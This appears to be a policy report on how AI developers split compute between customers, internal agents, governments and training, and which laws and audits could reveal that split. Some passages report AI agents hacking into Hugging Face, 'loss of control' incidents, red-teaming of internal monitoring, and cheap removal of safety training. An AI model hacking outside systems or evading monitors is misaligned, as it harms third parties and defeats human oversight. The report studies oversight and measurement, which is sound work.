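| Total | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Staff and agents, as a share of all compute | 5% | 30% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 22% | 49% |

Anthropic's September figures implied that agents directed at most about half of its research compute in one week of July. If research took between 66% and 73% of all compute, as the filing suggests, then agents directed, counting the training runs they launched, at most a little over a third of the total. This assumes that the July week resembled the first half of the year and that Anthropic meant the same thing by "research compute" in the September figures and the filing.

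Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and has not published how it divides the pool among customers, research and training. But to report a cost of revenue, its accountants need a rule for dividing the cost of shared chips, and the obvious rule is to divide it by measured use. So the company probably already has records that separate the chip hours used to serve customers from the rest.

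Later figures give only total compute spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute at 58% of revenue for the quarter. In the second quarter it was about 48%, or $5.6 billion. An outsider can't tell from the total whether the extra $4 billion or so went to serving customers or training the next model.

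### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Large listed companies report results by segment, a part of the business that management evaluates separately. Their segments follow product lines, and AI is part of all of them.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports results separately for Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. It puts the development costs of its general AI models in a separate item for company-wide activities, along with unrelated corporate costs. Readers can see roughly how large that item is, but not how much of it went to training Gemini. They also can't find how much Google spends on running Gemini for its own engineers. Meta has one segment for its social apps and another for headsets and similar devices, and most of its AI work falls under the apps. Microsoft has three segments, with Office and its Copilot assistant in one and the Azure cloud in another.

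None of these reports separates the cost of AI built into a company's own products from the cost of the servers that would have run those products anyway. For example, Google includes the cost of the AI summaries above its search results in Google Services, together with the cost of ordinary search. These summaries are customer use only in a weak sense, because the person searching didn't choose them and advertisers pay for the service.

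A new American accounting rule will help a little. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed companies must break each main expense line into categories that include staff pay and depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment they own. Alphabet's report for 2027 should therefore show how much of its R&D expense is depreciation, though that figure will combine AI chips with other equipment and buildings. Rented compute has no category of its own, so a developer that rents its chips could include the cost in a remainder that it only has to describe in words.

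### Why dollars are a poor substitute for hours

Denain and Wu assume that one chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD under many contracts, so it probably pays different prices for different work. Suppose that it served customers on $3 chips and did research on equally fast $1.50 chips. The 34% of spending that went to serving customers would then cover only 20% of the chip-hours. With the prices reversed, it would cover 50%. Denain and Wu add that research chips often sit idle between runs, so a dollar spent on research may buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run.

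Compute spending also follows contracts more closely than use. Anthropic records most compute costs as capacity becomes available, regardless of demand that month, and buys short-term capacity at higher prices when demand exceeds its supply. A month of heavy customer use could therefore raise the cost per hour of compute with little change in the number of hours.

Some compute suppliers have reasons to charge unusual prices. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Alibaba indirectly held 13.66% of MiniMax in December 2025, and MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. If a supplier gave a discount because it owned shares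 in the developer, the developer's accounts would understate how much compute it used.

Owned chips cause a different distortion. Before electricity and buildings, a $30,000 chip costs 57 cents an hour if its owner spreads the price over six years, and 86 cents if over four years. Two companies with identical fleets could therefore report quite different R&D costs. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so some of its spending may move from rent to depreciation. It will also lease Google-designed chips from Broadcom for about $161 billion before interest. Depending on how Anthropic accounts for the leases, the interest may appear outside both cost of revenue and R&D.

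Revenue-sharing deals can put compute spending in another company's accounts. Epoch AI's $1.8 billion figure for OpenAI's inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Cost of revenue can also overstate compute spending. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, but some of that money may not have paid for compute, because Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic records its resellers' cut under sales and marketing instead, so the two companies' costs of revenue may not cover the same expenses.

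### When investors could demand the division

American securities law requires companies to disclose many kinds of information material to investors, though it doesn't mention compute allocation. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. SEC rules also require managers to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income.

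Anthropic's own figures support the case that how it allocates compute is material. The company reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so it could probably have sold the hours that went to internal agents. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. Moving 5% of its compute, or about $450 million, from internal work to customers might have added $3 billion of revenue, more than four times its operating loss for the period. This estimate assumes that the chips were interchangeable and that the extra customers would have paid average prices.

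In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Some had gone to Microsoft's own products and research teams instead.

Internal use may also matter to investors because a company's strategy may depend on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor might reasonably want to know how much compute that plan receives.

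A developer would answer that it has already disclosed its total spending, its shortage of capacity and its plan, and that a precise split would help competitors. Managers can often satisfy the rule on trends without giving figures, for example by writing that internal use is growing and limits sales. A company that said nothing about internal use in its annual report would also be fairly safe from private lawsuits. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it makes another statement misleading. The law is stricter for share-sale documents, because buyers can sue if a registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require it to include.

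Since 2024, segment-reporting rules have required American listed companies, even those with a single segment, to disclose the significant expenses that they count in each segment's profit and regularly report to the executive who allocates resources, usually the chief executive. If that executive received a monthly cost for internal inference, and the cost was significant, the company might have to publish it. A company could avoid this by giving the executive the figure in chip-hours, since hours aren't an expense.

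Materiality also depends more on money than on danger. An agent with permission to launch training runs might use 50,000 chip-hours a month, which at $1.95 an hour costs less than $100,000. Investors in a company of Anthropic's size would not need to know about it.

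## Government use and open-weight models run on private machines

An American listed company must disclose the revenue from any single customer that supplies at least 10% of its total, and accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer. This is the closest thing to a duty to report business with governments, but federal sales are unlikely to reach 10% of an AI developer's revenue soon. Ten per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $1.6 billion, eight times the ceiling of the agreement it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Even a company that reached the threshold wouldn't have to name the customer. Most public information about government use of AI comes from governments' own lists.

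### What the American inventories count

A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for these inventories. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community to update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and publish a version of it.

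OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in an entry. The agency names the use, describes the problem it is meant to solve and the system's outputs, names any vendor, and states whether the use is in development, on trial, in operation or retired. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses in full operation, the agency answers nine more questions on topics such as testing, staff training and appeals. No field records the number of users, requests or tokens processed, or the amount of computing used.

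Some of the heaviest uses barely appear in agency reports, because an agency may report 20 common commercial uses, from unlocking a phone with face recognition to writing code, once for the whole agency. An agency with three programmers trying out a coding assistant therefore makes the same entry as one with 3,000 programmers running coding agents all day.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 individual uses, including 445 high-impact ones, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports 70%. The higher figure is based on the roughly 1,750 entries in the 2024 list when OMB first published it, and the lower one on the later total of 2,133, a revision that FedScoop also reported.

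Neither percentage measures growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase from the revised 2024 total. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was mainly because the agency had begun to include research projects it hadn't reported before. Agencies have already retired about 9% of the listed uses, and most of the rest are still in development or on trial. The list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said it had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

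A few official figures describe the scale of government use. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated numbers of licences for common commercial uses. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The government had over 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

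These figures count people, who differ enormously in how much computing they use. If 10,000 employees at one agency each asked a chatbot five questions a day, at a cost of one cent a question, they would use $500 of inference a day. If 100 programmers at another agency ran agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, at over $600 a day each, they would use more than $60,000 a day, over a hundred times as much compute with a hundredth as many licences.

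### What governments pay

Discounts make spending a less reliable guide to how much agencies use AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced that they could have ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. An agency could therefore give every employee a chatbot and record $1 or less in spending. The three deals were due to expire at the end of September 2026.

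Larger contracts are hard to interpret for other reasons. Federal agencies spent $831 million on AI-related software contracts in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but that total covers far more than the models discussed here. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. At $1.95 per chip-hour, $200 million would buy about 103 million chip-hours, slightly more than the invented developer uses in total in a month. But the Pentagon may spend much less than that, or spend the money on engineers' time.

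Cloud bills are probably the best existing record of how much AI agencies use. The FBI's chief AI officer said the developers' prices were "a little steep", so the bureau gets tokens and processing through cloud companies. These companies generally charge for hosted models by the token, so an agency that buys this way could total its tokens for the year. OMB already tells each agency's chief AI officer to support efforts to track AI spending, and it could add a field to the inventory for annual tokens by vendor. A developer could then convert its tokens into accelerator-hours, since it knows how many tokens each of its models produces per hour.

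Such a field would still depend on what agencies choose to include. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact and deleted the risk information it had previously published.

### Defence and national security

The American inventories leave out the uses that are hardest for outsiders to judge. OMB excludes AI in national security systems, and Congress exempted the whole Defense Department, as the department's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) confirms. The department has an internal inventory, and in 2022 the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that it write a high-level plan for compiling that inventory. In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), OMB asked agencies for metrics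 on uses they didn't have to list individually, but it dropped the request in its 2025 instructions.

OMB's definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do defence research. One of these is Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced plans to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. The government owns Venado's chips, so a record of OpenAI's compute would omit the model's use there, and that use might not appear in any agency's inventory either.

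The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that anyone, including a private contractor, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion mentions only systems, not models, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to companies and to an army still has to document the model, but it doesn't have to report how much the army uses it.

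For civilian government, the Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Once the rules for high-risk AI apply, public authorities will have to register their use of these systems, for example to decide who gets welfare benefits. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only the European Commission and national supervisors can read. Those entries omit the description of inputs and logic that public entries contain. Neither part records how much a system is used, and a chatbot that a ministry uses for drafting wouldn't normally be in the database.

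The United Kingdom collects more useful information through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. One field covers the frequency and scale of use, where a department might give the number of applications a tool handles in a month. If a tool summarises 50,000 letters a month and uses 3,000 tokens on each, it processes 150 million tokens a month. The standard has exemptions for national security and does not cover most tools that civil servants use only among themselves.

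Secrecy matters here because governments can push a developer towards fewer safeguards. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its AI be used in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The argument that customers keep AI safe assumes that they leave because a product is unreliable, but the government left because the product was too restricted.

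### Federal activity in the state laws

California and New York both exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The statutes don't include a reason, but there is a strong constitutional one. The Supremacy Clause bars states from regulating federal operations directly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court also struck down a state law that put heavier burdens on federal contractors than on other employers. A state that made developers assess and limit the harm from military operations would come close to supervising those operations. Developers may also lack the clearance to know about them.

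The exclusion applies to harms from lawful federal activity, not to models, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish a framework covering its other risks. Unlawful federal activity remains inside the definition, as does anything a foreign army or a state police force does. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful military exercise. The exercise is federal activity, but the framework must address the risk of such escapes. I think the better reading is that the exclusion doesn't cover the escape, because nobody in the government chose it.

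California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If California one day required developers to report the compute they use to serve governments, a secrecy clause in an intelligence contract could override that requirement. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to cover only nongovernmental bodies, so a federal agency that trained its own frontier model wouldn't count as a developer and would have no duties under the act.

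Supplying a model only to the government still counts as deployment in both states, except when an agency receives it mainly for evaluation. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model of this kind today must publish a transparency report. It may redact what national security requires, but the public would still learn that the model exists.

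The report wouldn't give the amount of use. Neither state nor the EU requires a developer to report how much it serves to governments. The invented developer could fill in its ledger's row for government use, 10 million hours, from its own billing records, but no AI law discussed so far would require it to.

### Who owes what when weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no billing records for much of the model's use. The state laws treat publishing the weights as deployment because it lets third parties copy and modify the model. The duties under these laws then fall mainly on the original developer.

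| Who | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes the weights | Transparency report, if it used more than 10^26 operations | All systemic-risk duties above 10^25; lighter duties below it |
| Someone who modifies the model and publishes the result | Probably none, unless the modifier itself used more than 10^26 operations | A provider's duties if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute |
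| Website that offers the weights for download | None | None as a model provider |
| Person or company running the model privately | None | Depends on the use, with no report on volume |

After the release, the developer must still report critical safety incidents. But it may never discover one, because it can't see what happens on other people's machines, and neither state requires it to look. The developer can count downloads from its own site, but it doesn't have to include that number in the transparency report.

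The EU's rules cover more open models than the American ones because the EU's threshold is lower. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the American ones. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, so Meta has to assess and reduce those risks, but it has until August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before August 2025.

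The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models below the threshold from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use to research or non-commercial purposes, and models that people have to pay for.

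The EU has good reason to exempt some published models from documentation rules, since anyone can inspect them and a small research group may have no staff for paperwork. But that documentation would include the provider's training compute and energy consumption, so the EU gives up the few compute figures it could otherwise request for these models.

### When someone else changes the model

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At the training speed assumed earlier, that would take about 9 million H100-hours and cost about $17 million. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. A modifier that crosses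 the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the model has systemic risk, it must also assess risk and notify the Commission.

California's version is less clear. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts later modifications towards the threshold, so the modified model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, appears to be a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and this company used only a fifth of that amount. The original developer didn't pass it either. On this reading, the model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. New York's text has the same wording, so it has the same problem. In the EU, the original developer would have systemic-risk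 duties, but the company that modified the model would not become a provider, because it added only 22% to the compute.

Compute is a poor test of how much a modification matters. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200. At $1.95 per chip-hour, $200 buys about a hundred chip-hours, or roughly 10^20 operations. The EU's compute limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is more than 20,000 times higher, even on the default figure. The Commission may have wanted to exempt the many people who make small changes, which is reasonable, but the compute test also exempts people who remove safeguards.

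### Running a model privately

None of these laws requires a person who downloads a model and runs it at home to report anything. New York's clause on daily fines comes closest, because it refers to any person who "operates" a large frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. Read alone, it might cover someone running an open model at home. But the clause penalises only the absence of a statement that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

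The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from users' duties. A business has some duties if its use is high-risk. For example, a company that ran an open-weight model to rank job applicants would have to arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months, once those rules apply. The logs could show how much the company used the model, but it would have to share them only if a regulator asked. If it used the model only to write software, these duties would not apply.

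### What hosts, chip sellers and large users could report

Websites that distribute weights can count downloads, and Hugging Face shows each model's count for the past month. These counts don't reliably measure use, because one download may supply a thousand machines, while an automated test may download the same model every night without doing any useful work with it. Companies that run open models for paying customers have better records, but a regulator would mainly subtract the hours in those records from a total, much as it would with reports from cloud providers.

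Chip sellers know how many chips each customer bought but can't see what the customer runs on them. Their records could still help a regulator decide whom to ask. This would work only for chips made for data centres, because a shop that sells a graphics card can't tell whether the buyer wants to play games or run a language model.

Asking large private users directly would probably produce the most information for the effort. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would exclude households and most university departments. A site of that size draws about 1.4 megawatts, so in the EU it would already exceed the threshold for yearly data-centre energy reports. Those reports could also include the number of accelerator-hours the operator spent running open-weight models for its own purposes. A bank that ran such models on 2,000 H100s half the time would report about 730,000 hours a month. A hundred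 such banks would report 73 million hours, nearly three quarters of the invented developer's total.

Leaving out individuals would make the total only slightly less accurate. Suppose a million enthusiasts each ran a model for an hour a day on a graphics card a third as fast as an H100. They would use about 10 million H100-equivalent hours a month, less than 0.1% of the capacity of the world's AI chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ten times as many enthusiasts would still use less than 1%.

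The privacy objection is much stronger for individuals. Many people run a model on their own machine because they don't want anyone else to see their medical questions or their clients' documents. A register of who downloaded which model would resemble a record of library loans. A bank's yearly total of hours of AI use would not reveal such private details, although a company might object that the figure would help rivals guess its plans. The regulator could address that concern by publishing only industry totals.

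Researchers have a different complaint, which is that a duty to register or file reports might deter small groups from studying open-weight models. Academics use these models to learn how the systems work, because developers of closed models rarely let outsiders examine the weights. New York's exemption for accredited universities in the state wouldn't help an independent researcher. A high threshold for the duty would solve most of the problem for users, but it would do less for a website that had to identify everyone who downloaded a model, since some people would download it elsewhere.

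Even if websites had to count downloads, users could still get model weights elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers it had approved, and within about two weeks copies were circulating on BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. Website download counts would have included none of those copies.

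## Checking the reports, and the use they would still miss

A regulator that collected quarterly figures on how large developers divide their chip-hours would have to decide whether the figures are accurate. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total from its electricity or cloud spending, but the breakdown is in the developer's own records. Several kinds of people and instruments could give the regulator access to those records or partly replace them.

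### Scheduler logs

A program called a scheduler assigns a developer's chips to jobs. It records who submitted each job, which chips ran it, and when it started and stopped. An auditor with these logs could check a ledger in two steps.

The auditor would first compare the total logged hours with the developer's capacity. The invented developer's 137,000 chips can run for about 100 million hours in a month. If the logs covered only 92 million, either some chips were idle or a cluster was missing from the logs. Supplier invoices and electricity bills would help show which.

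The auditor would then check the labels without reading every job. It could draw 400 chip-hours at random and establish what the job behind each one was for. If 60 of the 400 were work for staff and agents, the estimated share would be 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 11.5% and 18.5%. That is precise enough to distinguish a developer with a 15% share from one with a 45% share.

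The logs have one serious gap. A scheduler may record the service that runs a popular model as a single job lasting months, although staff and customers both send requests to it. To divide those hours between staff and customers, the auditor would also need the service's request records. Account types and token counts would be enough, so the auditor wouldn't have to read anything customers wrote.

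No AI law in force routinely opens these logs to outsiders. The European Commission could request them if it needed them to assess compliance, and Illinois's auditors might see some of them if a developer had made a promise about usage in its framework. Other industries are inspected much more closely. Kwon and Casper point out that federal inspectors work inside American nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

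### What METR has seen

METR has probably come closest to such a check. For a joint risk report in 2026, METR got access to the strongest internal models of four developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Charnock and colleagues. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

The terms of outside review have varied a lot. For a review of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about particular passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

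METR got closest to compute records when it studied how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. From 12 August to 29 October it had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wrote that it was "confident" the acceleration was not caused by Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider couldn't have ruled out that cause without good data on training compute, so the company evidently has records that a reviewer can use.

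METR's estimate of the speed-up itself is much less precise. From benchmark scores, METR estimated a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for one of its models, and METR attributes the difference to its own use of newer, unreleased models. METR also treated informal staff polls, in which people claimed to work up to 12 times faster, as very weak evidence.

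Even with this access, METR did not fully agree with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR was studying the speed of research, though, not how Anthropic divided its chips. Redactions like those Anthropic made to its report would be a smaller problem for a compute audit, since an auditor could confirm that a published figure of 15% was right to within a few points without revealing anything else. A harder problem is that METR worked largely from records that Anthropic gave it. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewers could leave a cluster out of its records, so an auditor should compare the company's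 logs with invoices from outside the company.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

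#### Anthropic's arrangement

Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise publicly.

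Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't publish, and offers evaluators access instead. So METR's team could probably learn how Anthropic divides its compute if it asked. The ban on customer data needn't prevent this, as long as Anthropic doesn't treat a count of tokens per account as customer data. But METR's task is to assess risk, and the announcement doesn't commit METR to checking or publishing a compute share.

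Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is paid directly by Anthropic and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

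#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access looks much narrower than the "employee level" Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
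| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, including during internal use | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it meets |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors can access resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, according to OpenAI's description in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI doesn't mention scheduler logs or compute records there.

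Two of the projects could still produce partial figures. METR will be able to sample the attempts that models make in the reinforcement-learning run. It could estimate how much of the run's compute went to producing output if OpenAI also told it how many attempts there were. Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. To say how strong the evidence for that claim is, Apollo would need to know how much internal use there was, because finding no subversion attempts in a thousand hours of records is much weaker evidence than finding none in ten million.

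Publishing such a figure might be difficult. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be the natural place to audit compute figures.

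An earlier visit shows how little time an evaluator may get. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six days would be short even for adding up chip-hours, though that would be far easier to automate than interpreting what hundreds of agents were trying to do.

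### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump encouraged each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

OpenAI describes its commitment as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor of those controls would ask whether OpenAI monitors its agents, who responds to an alert, and whether the response works. The auditor might also ask how many agents there are, to judge whether the monitoring can keep up, but could finish without learning what fraction of the company's chips those agents used. Both companies cite the accord in announcing their evaluators, so by late 2026 its main practical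 effect on measurement was the evaluators' access, subject to any limits each company had set.

### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

An employee could reveal a false compute figure, but few would recognise one. A researcher knows roughly how many chips her own team uses, while it is mainly the people who run the clusters and pay for them who know how compute is divided overall. A finance manager who noticed that the quarterly figures didn't match the bills would probably fall outside California's whistleblower clause, and New York's Act has no such clause.

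Firings at OpenAI may also discourage people from speaking. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this account.

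A lawsuit can produce records that employees would be afraid to copy. In its case against OpenAI, California describes the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Either side might want to know how much the agents were running, to argue about whether 80 is many, and parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from each other. Those documents might stay under seal, and they would cover only one company's past use.

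### Measuring the chips themselves

Physical measurements could in principle remove the need to trust anyone's labels. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results at the same time, so their power use rises and falls in step. A chip that serves requests draws a burst of power while processing a prompt and less while generating the reply, and its load follows user demand. Researchers at Microsoft described these patterns in 2023.

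Researchers have tried to identify jobs this way on academic machines. In 2022 a group at MIT released labelled records from a university supercomputer so that others could compete to recognise types of neural network by their chip use. Good results on those records would not show that the method works at a company with a hundred thousand chips and a reason to disguise its work.

The main obstacle to measuring the non-market share is separating staff requests from customers' requests, not labelling hours accurately. In the invented ledger, 70 million hours are inference for customers, governments and staff, and 30 million are training and synthetic data. An instrument that labelled 95% of hours correctly would report inference as 68% of the total (0.95 × 70 plus 0.05 × 30), close to the true 70%. But like a cloud company's traffic records, it couldn't separate the two kinds of request, so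 staff could account for almost none of that 68% or almost all of it.

Other research aims to check a developer's claims about a particular training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing, which an inspector could compare with the developer's declared training record. This might expose a hidden training run, but it wouldn't show who used the finished model. None of the laws in force depends on either kind of measurement.

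### Completing the ledger

We can compare the rules using the invented developer's 100 million monthly hours. Its staff and agents use 15% of those hours. Adding governments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data brings the broad non-market share to 45%.

The table gives the range of shares that would remain possible for the best-informed reader under each rule. It assumes that everyone can estimate the total from the developer's electricity use, and that the developer files the most informative report the rule requires.

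| Rule or proposal | What the public would know | What the regulator would know | Staff and agents (true share 15%) | Broad share (true share 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force or taking effect by January 2027** | | | | |
| California, New York and Illinois | General procedures; facts about released models | Summaries of risk with no required quantities | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| EU AI Act and code | Little beyond summaries | Training compute; a description of uses | 0–70% | 0–100% |
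| Accounts of a listed company | Research takes 45% of compute spending | The same | 0–45% | 0–100% |
| Accounts and EU figures together | As for accounts | Training compute and research spending | 15% | 15–100% |
| **Proposed** | | | | |
| Reports on electricity or cloud rental | At most a ceiling on the total | A ceiling, or part of the total | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Commerce Department's 2024 rule | Nothing | Size of clusters; training runs | 0–70% | 0–100% |
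| Compute question from Charnock and colleagues | 80% of internal inference runs on internally deployed models | The same, perhaps in more detail | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Reports on any deployment above 5 million hours | Nothing | One internal model passes the threshold | 5–100% | 5–100% |
| Dean and Larsen's breakdown | 55% serves customers | The same | 0–45% | 0–100% |
| Chan and colleagues' breakdown | Perhaps an industry aggregate | Seven categories, with internal inference separate | 15% | 35–90% |
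| The seven-part question suggested earlier | Percentages for each row | Hours for each row | 15% | 45% |

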